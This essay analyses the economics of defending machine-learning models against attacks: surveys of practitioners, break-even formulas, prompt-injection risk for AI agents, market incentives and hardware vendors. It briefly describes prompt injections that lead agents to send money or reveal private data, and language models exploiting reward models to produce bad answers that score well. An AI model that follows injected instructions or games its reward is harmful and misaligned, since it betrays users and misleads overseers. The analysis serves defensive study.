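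Most of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had nobody whose job was to protect the model. When asked who should do it, they variously suggested the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department and the owner of the company. Only one reported a team dedicated to attacks on models. In contrast, most of Boenisch and colleagues' respondents said someone took care of model security, but some companies of every size had nobody doing so.

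Defences are harder to organise when companies divide the work between teams. Suppose an attacker plants a pattern in the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever that pattern appears. The people who collect the data could notice first, then the people who train the model, but the damage appears only once customers use the product. Several interviewees did not know what the other teams did, and some trusted data because it came from inside the company or from a client. An interviewee in banking had never worked on a project with the security team and said the two teams lived in "two different sets of worlds".

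Clients rarely ask for protection either. Only one interviewee, a defence contractor, remembered an assignment that explicitly included attacks on models. Even this contractor's clients often did not ask for protection, and the team had to insist on it. A freelancer who delivers exactly what a client orders will leave out a defence the client has never heard of.

### Time, experts and lost accuracy

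The people Mink and colleagues interviewed saw time and money as obstacles once they had heard about the attacks. Some said that tight deadlines left no time to develop a defence, or even to read enough to understand one. The defence contractor estimated that a company would need three or four experts, at a cost of "millions of dollars a year for all the resources". That total could include computing, but the contractor talked only about people. Mink and colleagues mention in their review of earlier research that certified defences may require larger models, but they don't report any interviewee raising this as a problem.

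This is not surprising for small models. Wong and colleagues trained a robust classifier of small photographs in six minutes on one graphics card, which is less time than a developer could spend reading a paper about the method. The extra compute could matter far more to a company that trains very large models or would have to classify 100 noisy copies of every input. Most of the interviewees worked on problems such as sales forecasts, property values and product recommendations, so their answers are a poor guide to such companies.

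Many interviewees said they would look for a ready-made defence in a programming library or from their cloud provider. None knew of one, although several free libraries existed. But a library does not remove all the work. One interviewee said that reproducing the results of research papers was never straightforward, and Debenedetti and colleagues had the same difficulty.

Interviewees refused most firmly when robust methods would reduce accuracy. One who had built financial models explained that a bank loses money when its predictions get worse, so the security staff would have to adapt to the model, not the other way round. Another thought clients would accept lower accuracy if an attack could make the whole project collapse. Both positions make sense, because worse predictions lose the bank money every day, while robustness helps only if someone attacks.

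A more recent survey also points to accuracy. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked 12 professionals which aspect of a machine learning project security practices would affect most. 68%, or about eight people, chose the model's accuracy, and the rest split evenly between the time the model takes and its overall performance. Among non-technical factors, the respondents rated ethics first, convenience second and money last.

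Kakkad and colleagues asked how security practices might affect a model, but did not establish that any company had rejected a defence because of those effects. They recruited their 12 participants through a university's alumni network and a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, so the answers may have been given long before the paper was published.

Similar caution applies to the interviews by Mink and colleagues. Many of their interviewees had just learned of the problem and could only guess what would hinder solving it, so their remarks about deadlines, salaries and accuracy are mostly predictions. None of these studies describes a developer who worked out the cost of adversarial training for a real product and then decided against using it.

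### How often each reason appears

| Study | Compute | Lost accuracy | Lack of knowledge | Low perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues, 28 organisations | Not reported | Not reported | 23 claimed no working knowledge | Mentioned, not counted |
| Boenisch and colleagues, 83 people | Not reported | Not reported | 24% had heard of none of four attacks | 35% did not call model security important |
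| Bieringer and colleagues, 15 people | Not reported | Not reported | 5 did not mention the attacks until asked | 7 doubted attackers' motives or abilities |
| Grosse and colleagues, 139 people | Not reported | Not reported | 71% claimed no knowledge of the attacks | 50% thought an attack within a year unlikely |
| Mink and colleagues, 21 people | Not reported | Several, not counted | Nearly half | Mentioned, not counted |
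| Kakkad and colleagues, 12 people | About 2, as time the model takes | About 8 | Not counted | Not counted |

The table cannot show which reasons matter most, because the researchers asked different questions. Grosse and colleagues asked whether attacks were relevant, so respondents had no particular reason to mention computing hardware. Only Mink and colleagues and Kakkad and colleagues asked directly about obstacles or side effects. The two columns on the right mostly record what people knew or believed, which does not by itself explain why they had no defence. That inference is easier to make about someone who had never heard of the attacks than about someone who had heard of them and thought them unlikely.

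Compute could still matter in a way that the interviewees would not notice. Developers need to know about adversarial training only because they have to switch it on. If the popular programming tools used it by default, even developers who had never heard of an adversarial example would get some protection, much as people who know nothing about encryption use it on a bank's website. Users would be reluctant to accept a default that made training several times slower and lowered accuracy. The makers of these tools may have decided against it for that reason, but the researchers interviewed only people who use the tools.

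### Who took part

Mink and colleagues found that one of 21 people had a defence in place. Their sample was not random, and even in a random sample this small, that result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 0.1% to 24%. Freelancers may also work to tighter deadlines and have less contact with a client's security staff than permanent employees do.

The online surveys probably attracted people with an unusual interest in the subject. Boenisch and colleagues did not pay participants and told them that the questions were about security and privacy. Of the 1,471 people who opened the link, 94 finished, and the researchers then excluded the students. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through online communities, including one for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, whose members presumably know more about attacks than most developers. Some people they approached declined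 because they felt they knew too little or found the topic irrelevant. Both surveys may therefore overstate how much developers know and do.

Large technology companies are harder to study. Bieringer and colleagues approached two multinationals, and both refused after assessing the risk of taking part. A company may refuse because its defences are weak or because they are strong and it wants to keep them secret, so we can't tell from the refusals what large companies do.

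Grosse and Bieringer led both the survey of 139 people and the 15 interviews, and they based the survey partly on what they learned in the interviews. Similar answers in the two studies are still useful, but they are weaker confirmation than similar answers from unconnected teams.

These studies are also dated. Boenisch and colleagues collected their answers in 2020, and Mink and colleagues published their study in 2023. Most interviewees built or trained models for a particular task, whereas many companies now rent a general language model and write instructions for it. A developer who rents a model usually cannot retrain it to resist attacks and has to choose other measures, such as filtering inputs or limiting what the model can do.

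### Ordinary companies and AI laboratories

The companies that build the leading language models know that their models can be attacked. They employ specialists in such attacks, and anyone with an account can try to jailbreak the models.

Cost affects these companies later, after they have built a defence. Anthropic first built the classifiers that guard Claude, then redesigned them to need less compute and refuse fewer harmless requests. This is better evidence that compute influences a developer's choice than the interviews with ordinary companies, because Anthropic had a working system and had measured its costs. But it is one company's account of its own work, and companies have less reason to publish the defences they abandoned.

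Ordinary companies may also get some protection without choosing it. Ten of the 28 organisations in the Microsoft interviews already bought machine learning as a service in 2020, and one expected its provider to supply robust algorithms. A respondent to the survey by Boenisch and colleagues hoped that the default security of Google's and Amazon's cloud services would be enough, though there was little basis for that hope at the time. Today a company that rents a language model may get the provider's safeguards with it, but providers design these around the dangers that worry them most. Anthropic's weapons classifiers, for instance, would not stop a prompt injection that makes a company's AI sales assistant reveal customer records.

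## When does a robust model pay for itself?

A robust model pays for itself when the losses it prevents from attacks exceed the losses from its lower accuracy plus the cost of its extra compute. Raff and colleagues argue that few companies meet this condition. Their conclusion depends mostly on how often attacks occur and how much damage a successful attack does, and less on the price of training.

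### The break-even condition

Suppose an ordinary model has standard accuracy A, and its robust counterpart has an accuracy penalty of z. Attackers supply a share p of all inputs. An ordinary error costs the company c_n, and an error that an attacker causes costs c_a. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. They also assume that attacks have no effect on the robust model, so its accuracy is A − z on every input. If d is the extra compute cost per prediction, the expected losses per prediction are

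$$\text{ordinary: } c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p$$

$$\text{robust: } c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z) + d$$

The robust model is cheaper when

$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) > c_n(1-p)\,z + d$$

The left side is the damage from attacks that the robust model resists. The right side is the damage from its additional ordinary errors, plus compute. (One equation in the paper has a minus sign where a plus belongs, but the final formula, for equal error costs, agrees with this one.)

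Suppose a model has 95% accuracy and 1% of its inputs are attacks. Ignore compute for now. If both kinds of error cost the same, the condition reduces to z < pA, so the company can give up at most 0.95 points of accuracy. Even the best robust CIFAR-10 model loses about twice that much compared with similar ordinary networks. If an attacked error costs 10 times as much as an ordinary one, the company can give up 8.7 points, and if it costs 100 times as much, about 48 points.

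A mistake caused by an attacker could plausibly cost much more than an accidental one. Raff and colleagues give the example of a program that approves loans. When it approves the wrong person by accident, the borrower may still repay, or a court may recover the money. A fraudster who tricks the program can move the money to a country that won't cooperate.

They also write that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but their formula implies the opposite. A successful attack on a model with 95% accuracy usually turns a correct answer into a wrong one. If the model is right only 60% of the time, four in ten attacks hit an answer that was already wrong.

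### When attacks still get through

No robust model resists attacks as well as this calculation assumes. Let r be the model's robust accuracy. The condition becomes

$$c_a\,p\,r > c_n(1-p)\,z + d$$

With 65% robust accuracy, a five-point penalty and equal costs, the robust model pays for itself only if attackers supply more than 0.05/0.70, or about 7%, of all inputs. The same formula gives the weight a leaderboard would have to put on robust accuracy before the robust model ranked first. The table shows how quickly the threshold falls as attacks become more damaging.

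| Cost of an attacked error, relative to an ordinary one | Attacks needed if the robust model gets 90% of them right | Attacks needed if it gets 65% right |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 1 input in 19 | 1 input in 14 |
| 10 times | 1 in 180 | 1 in 130 |
| 100 times | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 1,000 times | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 13,000 |

The break-even threshold depends less on robust accuracy than on the cost of an attack. Lowering robust accuracy from 90% to 65% raises the threshold by about 40%, while a tenfold change in the cost of an attack changes it by a factor of about ten.

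Assuming that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds overstates the robust model's advantage. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. At that rate, an ordinary model with 95% accuracy would still get about 64% of attacked inputs right. A robust model that gets 90% right would then have an advantage under attack of 26 percentage points, rather than the 90 it would have if every attack succeeded. With equal costs, it is the better choice only when attackers supply more than about 16% of inputs.

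A company also has to estimate p, which can change once attackers find a weakness. Raff and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample of predictions. If they check 3,900 and find no attack, the company can be 95% confident that attackers supply fewer than 1 input in 1,300. At a cost ratio of 100, this rules out the model with 65% robust accuracy. The model with 90% could still pay for itself, because it does so once 1 input in 1,800 is an attack. These conclusions hold only for the period of the check, since an attacker who discovers a reliable trick the following week can use it thousands of times.

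The same arithmetic helps explain why Anthropic puts classifiers in front of its language models. The version that cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to below 5% also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. Leaving compute aside, if a wrongly refused request did as much harm as a successful jailbreak, the classifiers would be worthwhile if more than about 1 in 210 requests were jailbreak attempts. If a successful jailbreak did 1,000 times as much harm, the threshold would be about 1 in 210,000.

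### Spreading the cost of compute

A company pays for adversarial training once per model, so the training cost per prediction falls as people use the model more. An extra $1 million of training compute adds a tenth of a cent to each of a billion predictions, but $10 to each of 100,000. The cost of lower accuracy stays the same per prediction, however much people use the model. If an ordinary error costs $1, losing five percentage points of accuracy costs about five cents per prediction.

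Let F be the extra cost of training, and suppose that prediction itself needs no more compute than before. The number of predictions needed to recover F is

$$N > \frac{F}{c_a\,p\,r - c_n(1-p)\,z}$$

Raff and colleagues put the cost of training an ordinary model at between $40 and $100,000. At the upper end, seven-step adversarial training adds $700,000 because it takes eight times as much compute. Suppose an ordinary error costs $1, an attacked error costs $100, and one input in 1,000 is an attack. A robust model with 65% robust accuracy and a five-point loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs then saves 1.5 cents per prediction and recovers its added training cost after about 47 million predictions. If only one input in 2,000 is an attack, the robust model loses money on every prediction and would not be worthwhile even if training were free.

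The accuracy penalty and the rate of attack determine whether a robust model can pay for itself, and the cost of training determines how much people must use it before it does. Compute costs should therefore deter small deployments the most, especially those that need an expensive model for few predictions. However, many small companies train cheap models, and at the lower end of the range the same eightfold increase adds $280.

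Frequent retraining makes the problem worse, as Raff and colleagues point out. A company that retrains every three months can spread each training bill over only three months of predictions. Randomised smoothing gains nothing from a larger deployment, because it classifies extra noisy copies of the input for every prediction.

### Which attacks are realistic?

Raff and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goals and knowledge. Besides poisoning, they consider inversion, in which the attacker recovers private training data or copies the model, and evasion, their term for attacks with adversarial examples.

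| Attack | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and theft | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the company is negligent, and "impractical" ones require more knowledge than they are worth. "Solvable" attacks can happen, but existing tools stop them without a robust model. The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement of an average company rather than on attack data.

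The argument for discounting white-box attacks is that someone with full access usually has an easier way to do the same harm. Altering a scan to change a patient's diagnosis takes more effort than editing the medical record. Malware writers can already hide their software from antivirus programs with ready-made tools, so they have little need for adversarial examples. Copying a model through its public interface can also be more work than building one. To copy a commercial translation service that covers over 100 languages, a thief would have to repeat the attack for about 5,000 language pairs.

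Raff and colleagues expect this to change. If a company improves only its ordinary security, an attack on the model will eventually become the easiest way in. AI may also make every kind of attack cheaper. In a joint report, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party describe an attacker who got into several of South Korea's largest banks within days. According to public reports, the attacker used an AI security-testing tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These seem to have been ordinary break-ins, which fits the claim that attackers have easier options than adversarial examples. They also suggest that work once limited to experts is getting cheaper.

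### Cheaper protections

Robust methods also have to compete with defences that don't change the model. Raff and colleagues suggest preventing poisoning by attaching a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label. If anyone later changes either, the signature no longer matches. An attacker would have to alter the example before the company labels it, or get a job as a labeller. Even then, the company could return to an earlier version of the data.

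For inversion, they recommend differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of randomness so that a model's answers reveal little about any one person. This also lowers accuracy somewhat, but the privacy protection can be proved mathematically, and Google, LinkedIn and the US Census Bureau have used it. A company can also keep its original data offline and put hidden marks in the working copy, which makes a stolen copy easier to recognise.

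The suggested defences against evasion are less technical. A company can ask for a credit card before it lets someone use the model, add hand-written rules, or watch for customers whose behaviour doesn't fit their stated purpose. Regular retraining can also stop an attack from working before the attacker gains much from it. But a company that uses adversarial training has to pay for it again each time it retrains, so one that relies on frequent retraining has less reason to pay for robustness.

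Raff and colleagues test these ideas on eight published cases. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and faked videos to get past a Chinese tax office's face-recognition system, and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. A fingerprint check, or a cryptographic key that people collect in person, would have made this much harder. In another, researchers found the list that Cylance's antivirus product used to avoid blocking safe programs. When they copied text from that list into malicious files, the product accepted the files as harmless. Raff and colleagues consider robust methods one of the few workable remedies in this case, because anyone could buy the product and examine it at home.

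They recommend robust methods for government bodies and their suppliers, for companies whose models become part of other companies' products, and for banks and other targets that offer attackers a large reward. Eight cases cannot show how common such situations are. Publicly known attacks are also a biased sample, since a victim may never notice an attack or may keep it secret.

### AI agents and prompt injection

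Checking customers' identities protects an AI agent that reads email or web pages much less, because a prompt injection can come from someone who has never been a customer. One malicious page can also attack every agent that visits it, so a single attacker can affect many users with little extra effort.

The possible damage is also greater, because an agent with access to an account can send money or reveal private messages, while a classifier can only give a wrong answer. Suppose that one document in 10,000 contains an injection, that every injection succeeds unless a defence stops it, that each success costs $5,000, and that failing at an ordinary task costs $1. A defence that stopped 65% of injections would then be worth having even if it made the agent fail at 32 more tasks in every 100.

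That figure is much lower for current agents, which resist most attempts. In Gray Swan's 2025 competition, about 3.3% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, the same defence would justify only about one extra failure in 100 tasks. The rate is an imperfect guide because it averages results across 22 agents and many participants were still experimenting, whereas an attacker who has found a working injection will reuse it.

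The cheapest protection is often to limit what the agent can do, for example by requiring the user's approval before it makes a payment. But each approval takes up time that the agent was meant to save the user. A robust model is worth more when companies give their agents more freedom.

### When someone else bears the loss

The break-even condition describes a company's interests only if c_a counts only the company's own losses. Suppose an attacked error does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary one, but customers bear nine-tenths of the damage from attacked errors. With 65% robust accuracy and a five-point drop in accuracy on ordinary inputs, the robust model reduces total losses once more than 1 input in 1,300 is an attack. It reduces the company's own losses only once attacks exceed 1 in 130. Between these two rates, the company can save money by using the less robust model, even though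 total losses are higher.

Security economists have studied this problem for decades. Ross Anderson argues in *Why Information Security is Hard* that perverse incentives cause insecurity at least as much as a lack of technical measures. The *Economics and Security Resource Page*, a reading list, gives the example of cash machine fraud. Banks suffered less of it in countries where customers had strong rights, because they could not dismiss complaints and so took more care. If AI companies respond the same way, some would adopt robust methods when they had to pay for more of the damage, even if the methods became no cheaper.

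### Buyers who can't see robustness

A company that pays for robustness may also be unable to charge for it if buyers can't recognize it. George Akerlof described this problem using second-hand cars. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore give a version with numbers, reprinted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007). A town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they might offer the average, $1,500. But nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only the lemons remain and the price falls to about $1,000. Similarly, users who can't tell a good antivirus program from a bad one may as well pay $10 instead of $20.

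Robustness is especially hard for buyers to see, because standard accuracy doesn't reveal it and testing it properly takes time and expertise.

Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that Akerlof's sellers know which cars are bad, whereas people who sell security are often as ignorant as their customers. It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security measures as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. Machine learning has a similar problem, since many researchers published defences in good faith that later failed. Requiring sellers to disclose what they know would do little good until someone had tested the models properly.

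In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people choose when part of a system's quality is hidden. They recruited 330 people to judge skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. In each of 30 rounds, participants could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones ("lemons") only 15%. A third of the lemons had a high advertised accuracy but failed because they did not generalise beyond their test data.

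Some participants saw only the advertised accuracy, which helped them avoid enough lemons to offset a doubling of the number on offer. Advertised accuracy was least useful when nine of the ten systems were lemons, because only one of the four systems with high advertised accuracy was then good. Even participants who could also see how well each system generalised handed over only about 58% of their decisions to a system, and earned about 20% less than if they had always used a good one.

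The experiment fixed prices and involved no attackers, so it could not show whether good sellers would leave the market. It does suggest that publishing standard accuracy helps buyers reject poor models but still leaves them exposed to models that fail outside the test.

### Does competition make models safer?

In economic theory, whether a robust model pays for itself depends on who pays for failures and whether safety makes the model less useful. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) analyses an established company and a newcomer. Each trains simple statistical models and can split its training data between performance and safety. The established company has to meet a stricter safety standard because the public and regulators watch it more closely.

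Let G be the performance that the established company loses by meeting this standard, even with unlimited data. A newcomer with no safety standard and N training examples has an error roughly proportional to N to the power −ν. It catches up when the two are equal:

$$N^{-\nu} \approx G \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \approx G^{-1/\nu}$$

The newcomer can therefore overtake a rival that has unlimited data. For ν = 0.34, an estimate from language models, halving G multiplies the data the newcomer needs by 7.7. So a robust method with a smaller accuracy penalty would make it much harder to win customers by neglecting safety.

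Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom for safety", because newcomers can gain from committing more safety violations. But they assume every user picks the best-performing model, so in their analysis customers who value safety cannot slow the race. They also don't consider whether the newcomer survives once it is large enough to attract the same scrutiny.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that competition can instead encourage companies to invest in preventing accidents. In this theory, several companies rent a language model from one provider and use it in competing products. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents cost the agencies money, so an agency that prevents them has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. This gives it an extra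 reason to invest.

Each agency wants a certain amount of safety training data, counting what the provider has already supplied:

$$k = \left(\frac{\beta\, b\, S}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

Here b measures how much accidents cost, λ is the price of data, β describes how quickly more data reduces accidents, and S measures how sensitive the agency's profit is to its costs. With two competitors, S is 2/(2 − γ) times the value that would maximise the industry's total profit, where γ runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. At γ = 0.9 and β = 1, each agency wants about 35% more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit.

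The provider has weaker incentives because it negotiates with each agency separately and receives only part of what its safety training is worth to them all. It may therefore invest too little, even when the agencies would together pay more. This affects companies that rent a model, since they depend on the provider to make it robust.

Tsoy assumes that the agencies bear the cost of accidents and that additional safety data never makes the model less useful. Neither assumption is safe for robust methods, which can reduce accuracy and often protect people other than the buyer. The analysis also excludes catastrophic risks. Its optimistic result applies best to visible, everyday failures that embarrass the company responsible.

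### What buyers pay for

Many American companies now use Chinese language models whose weights anyone can download. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that a House investigation attributes this to the models being cheap, easy to customise and good at their tasks. Mark Montgomery, a security expert at a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

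The companies' own accounts are less damning. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with its guests and hosts. It runs them on US servers, which greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each of which cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers.

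These cases show that price and performance attract buyers, but not that buyers rejected a more robust model to save money. The investigation was mainly about national security and dependence on China, and it calls for Congress to support American alternatives. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in the models' behaviour and security. If that is right, some buyers may have overlooked a weakness they would have paid to avoid.

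Open weights also undermine one of the cheaper protections, which is keeping the model secret. Raff and colleagues call white-box attacks impractical because few attackers know a company's model in detail. But if a company built its chatbot on an open model, an attacker can download that model and practise on it in private. The company's customised version will be different, but adversarial examples that work on one model often work on similar ones.

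### Will the market solve the problem?

Researchers disagree about whether models will become robust anyway as developers improve them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* casts doubt on this. It describes a program that FAR.AI trained to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The program used less than 14% as much training compute as KataGo and won 97% of its games against it. KataGo's developers had a strong incentive to make it hard to beat, but neither that incentive nor KataGo's skill was enough to make it robust.

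FAR.AI also describes a "robustness tax". In 2022 a leading certified defence had 84% standard accuracy on ImageNet, which ordinary models had reached four years earlier, so a company that adopted it would have been selling 2018-level accuracy. In March 2023, FAR.AI's researchers estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve the robustness problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved later, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. By "solved" they meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. These are personal estimates, and the researchers accept that more capable models are often more robust.

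Some other AI safety researchers expect commercial incentives to be enough, at least for one important use. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second program that predicts how people would rate each answer. The language model can learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward model and produce bad answers that score well. But people keep rating new answers during training, and developers use those ratings to correct the reward model. On this view, poor robustness mainly means that developers need more human ratings. They pay for those ratings themselves and can see when their product gets worse, so they have good reason to fix the problem.

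FAR.AI's researchers reply that the number of ratings could grow too fast. A developer can afford them if correcting one weakness also removes many similar ones, but they soon become too expensive if almost every weakness needs its own correction. The commercial argument also depends on people noticing the bad answers, and a failure that occurs once in a million conversations may never reach anyone who rates answers.

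## Do hardware vendors gain or lose from robust methods?

Chip vendors should welcome methods that make their customers use more chips. Adversarial training with seven attack steps takes eight times as much compute as ordinary training. If every developer adopted it and trained as many models as before, vendors would sell eight times as much training hardware. The claim that vendors' revenue discourages robust methods therefore needs a reason why vendors would turn down these sales. One possible reason is that the higher cost would make developers train far fewer models.

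### When higher compute needs raise revenue

Suppose a method multiplies the compute for each model by k, and developers respond by training fewer models:

$$N = N_0\,k^{-e}$$

N₀ is the number of models they trained before, and the exponent e measures how strongly they react to the extra cost. If the price of compute stays the same, a vendor's revenue R is proportional to the number of models times the compute for each:

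$$\frac{R}{R_0} = k \cdot k^{-e} = k^{1-e}$$

For k = 8, the result depends heavily on e.

| e | Models trained, compared with before | Vendor's revenue, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 12.5% | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 4.4% | 0.35 times |

The vendor loses only if e is greater than 1. At e = 1.5, developers would have to give up more than 95% of their models.

Most companies would probably not react so strongly, because compute is only part of what a model costs them. Let s be its share of the original cost. The total cost then rises by a factor of 1 + s(k − 1), and if the number of models depends on the total cost, revenue becomes

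$$\frac{R}{R_0} = \frac{k}{\big(1 + s(k-1)\big)^{e}}$$

With s = 10%, an eightfold increase in compute raises the total cost by 70%. Even at e = 1.5, the vendor's revenue would be 3.6 times its original level. At that value of e, the vendor would lose revenue only if compute made up more than 43% of the original cost. Such a high share is unlikely at a company whose main expense is salaries, but possible at a laboratory that trains very large models.

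Both formulas also assume that every developer has to use the robust method. A developer who finds it too expensive can keep using ordinary training, and the vendor keeps the sale. If the developers responsible for 1% of training compute switched to a method that needs eight times the compute, and nobody cut back, demand would rise by 7%. But developers with fixed budgets would buy the same hardware as before and train smaller models on it.

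For language models, the multipliers are so close to 1 that vendors stand to gain or lose little. With a multiplier of 1.003, the highest Canale calculated for spam classifiers, revenue changes by at most about 0.3% for any e between 0 and 2. Anthropic's latest classifiers add roughly 1% to the compute used to serve its users.

Nobody appears to have measured e for robust methods, so the formulas show only what would have to be true for vendors to lose.

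### A vendor that already sells all it can make

A vendor that cannot make more chips gains little from extra demand. Nvidia, which designs the graphics processors that most AI developers use, was in this position throughout the second half of 2026. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 103% more than a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of this came from data centre products.

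In August, customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's revenue would double the following year. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told analysts to expect growth of only about 70% because suppliers could not keep up (Martin, 2026, *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*). Analysts expected revenue of $411 billion for the current year, so the gap between the two forecasts was about $123 billion. On these figures, demand could have fallen about 15% below customers' forecasts without reducing Nvidia's sales.

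Nvidia has since raised its growth forecast to 75% (Kerravala, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, 2026). Demand still exceeded supply on December 1 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return*, 2026).

During such a shortage, a small change in demand mostly lengthens or shortens the queue of customers, and Nvidia ships the same number of chips. Extra demand could still help Nvidia charge more. Some resellers told Martin that they expected price increases, and Nvidia has revised its pricing for the next fiscal year because of rising costs, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

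In the long term, however, Nvidia would have a good reason to promote any method that used eight times as much compute if demand weakened after its suppliers had expanded. By late October it had made $390 billion in supply commitments, and Kerravala reports that its supply agreements run to the end of the decade. It has also announced agreements with two manufacturers, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, to expand production of substrates, the layered boards on which chips sit.

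The hardware shortage may discourage robust methods more than vendors' preferences do. Martin reports that customers have waited up to a year for Nvidia systems. A developer who has waited that long may not want to use seven-eighths of the compute for attack steps.

High prices have a similar effect. Nvidia's operating profit for the quarter was $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue. If it charged only enough to cover its costs, its prices would fall by about two-thirds, and developers could buy eight times as much hardware for what 2.6 times as much costs now. During a shortage, though, lower prices would also attract more buyers and lengthen the queue. Developers would face these costs whether or not Nvidia intended to discourage adversarial training.

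### What the hardware benchmark measures

Chip makers help run MLPerf, the best-known public benchmark for AI hardware, which belongs to MLCommons, a consortium whose members include Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Google. The training benchmark measures how long a system takes to train a particular model to a fixed level of quality. The inference benchmark measures how fast a system handles requests while staying close to a reference model's accuracy. The 2025 rounds included language models, image generators and recommendation systems, but none of the tasks measured accuracy under attack.

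One of MLPerf's older tasks was to train a ResNet-50 to 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet. A robust model could not have finished it, since an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the RobustBench ranking has a standard accuracy of about 64%. MLPerf's main division also requires everyone to train the same model in essentially the same way, so that differences in speed come from the hardware and its software. A vendor whose chips were unusually good at adversarial training could not show it there.

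This omission probably does little to discourage adversarial training. Buyers use MLPerf to choose a machine, and they choose a training method separately. When a chip maker speeds up ordinary training to get a better MLPerf result, adversarial training usually gets faster too, because it consists of the same forward and backward passes.

MLCommons also publishes AILuminate, the safety benchmark on which leading language models did worse when people tried to jailbreak them. AILuminate ranks models and has no effect on a chip's MLPerf result, but it draws attention to poor robustness. Its publication suggests that the consortium's hardware members don't want to keep developers from thinking about the problem.

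### Vendors' own work on robustness

Several hardware companies have helped to develop robust methods. IBM, which makes mainframe computers and AI chips, released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox as free software in 2018. In 2020 the US defence research agency DARPA chose Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology to lead a team in GARD, a programme to protect machine learning from deliberate deception. IBM also took part. DARPA paid for this research, so Intel's involvement is weak evidence about whether it expected robust methods to increase chip sales.

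Nvidia has worked on methods that need a lot of compute. In 2022 Weili Nie and colleagues, from Nvidia and several universities, introduced DiffPure, which cleans each picture before it reaches a classifier. It first adds noise to drown out an attacker's small changes. A diffusion model, a kind of image generator, then removes the noise in many small steps, each of which takes a pass through a large network. Later tests with stronger attacks showed less protection than the original paper reported.

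Nvidia gives away NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for screening language models' prompts and answers, and maintains garak, a program that searches the models for weaknesses such as jailbreaks. Many of the checks in NeMo Guardrails make an extra call to a language model, so they increase demand for the hardware Nvidia sells.

A vendor may gain even more if such protection persuades cautious companies to adopt AI. If guardrails added 1% to the compute each customer needs and led 5% more companies to deploy a model, demand would rise by about 6%, mostly from the new customers.

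These projects make it unlikely that vendors oppose robust methods, but they don't show that vendors promote them strongly. Publishing free software costs a company like Nvidia very little, and none of these vendors has made adversarial training a standard part of how its customers build models.

### The hardware lottery

Hardware can also influence which methods succeed without anyone intending it. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, wrote that a research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. One of her main examples is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary ideas by the end of the 1980s, but networks with many layers became widely successful only around 2012, when researchers were training them on graphics processors. These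 chips were developed for video games but happened to be very good at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need.

Adversarial training also happens to suit graphics processors, because each attack step is another forward and backward pass. Wong and colleagues' seven-step training took no longer than the K + 1 formula predicts, which indicates that the processors do not handle these steps badly.

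The attack steps' one disadvantage is that they must run one after another, whereas a chip can classify many of randomised smoothing's noisy copies at once.

Other routes to robustness may have lost out because they didn't suit the available hardware. Some certified defences search through the possible states of a network's units to prove that no attack can succeed. Early programs for this relied on general-purpose solvers, which follow many branching paths and run poorly on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN, which does much of this work on graphics processors, has repeatedly won the field's annual competition since 2021. Its success could be due to better mathematics as well as faster hardware.

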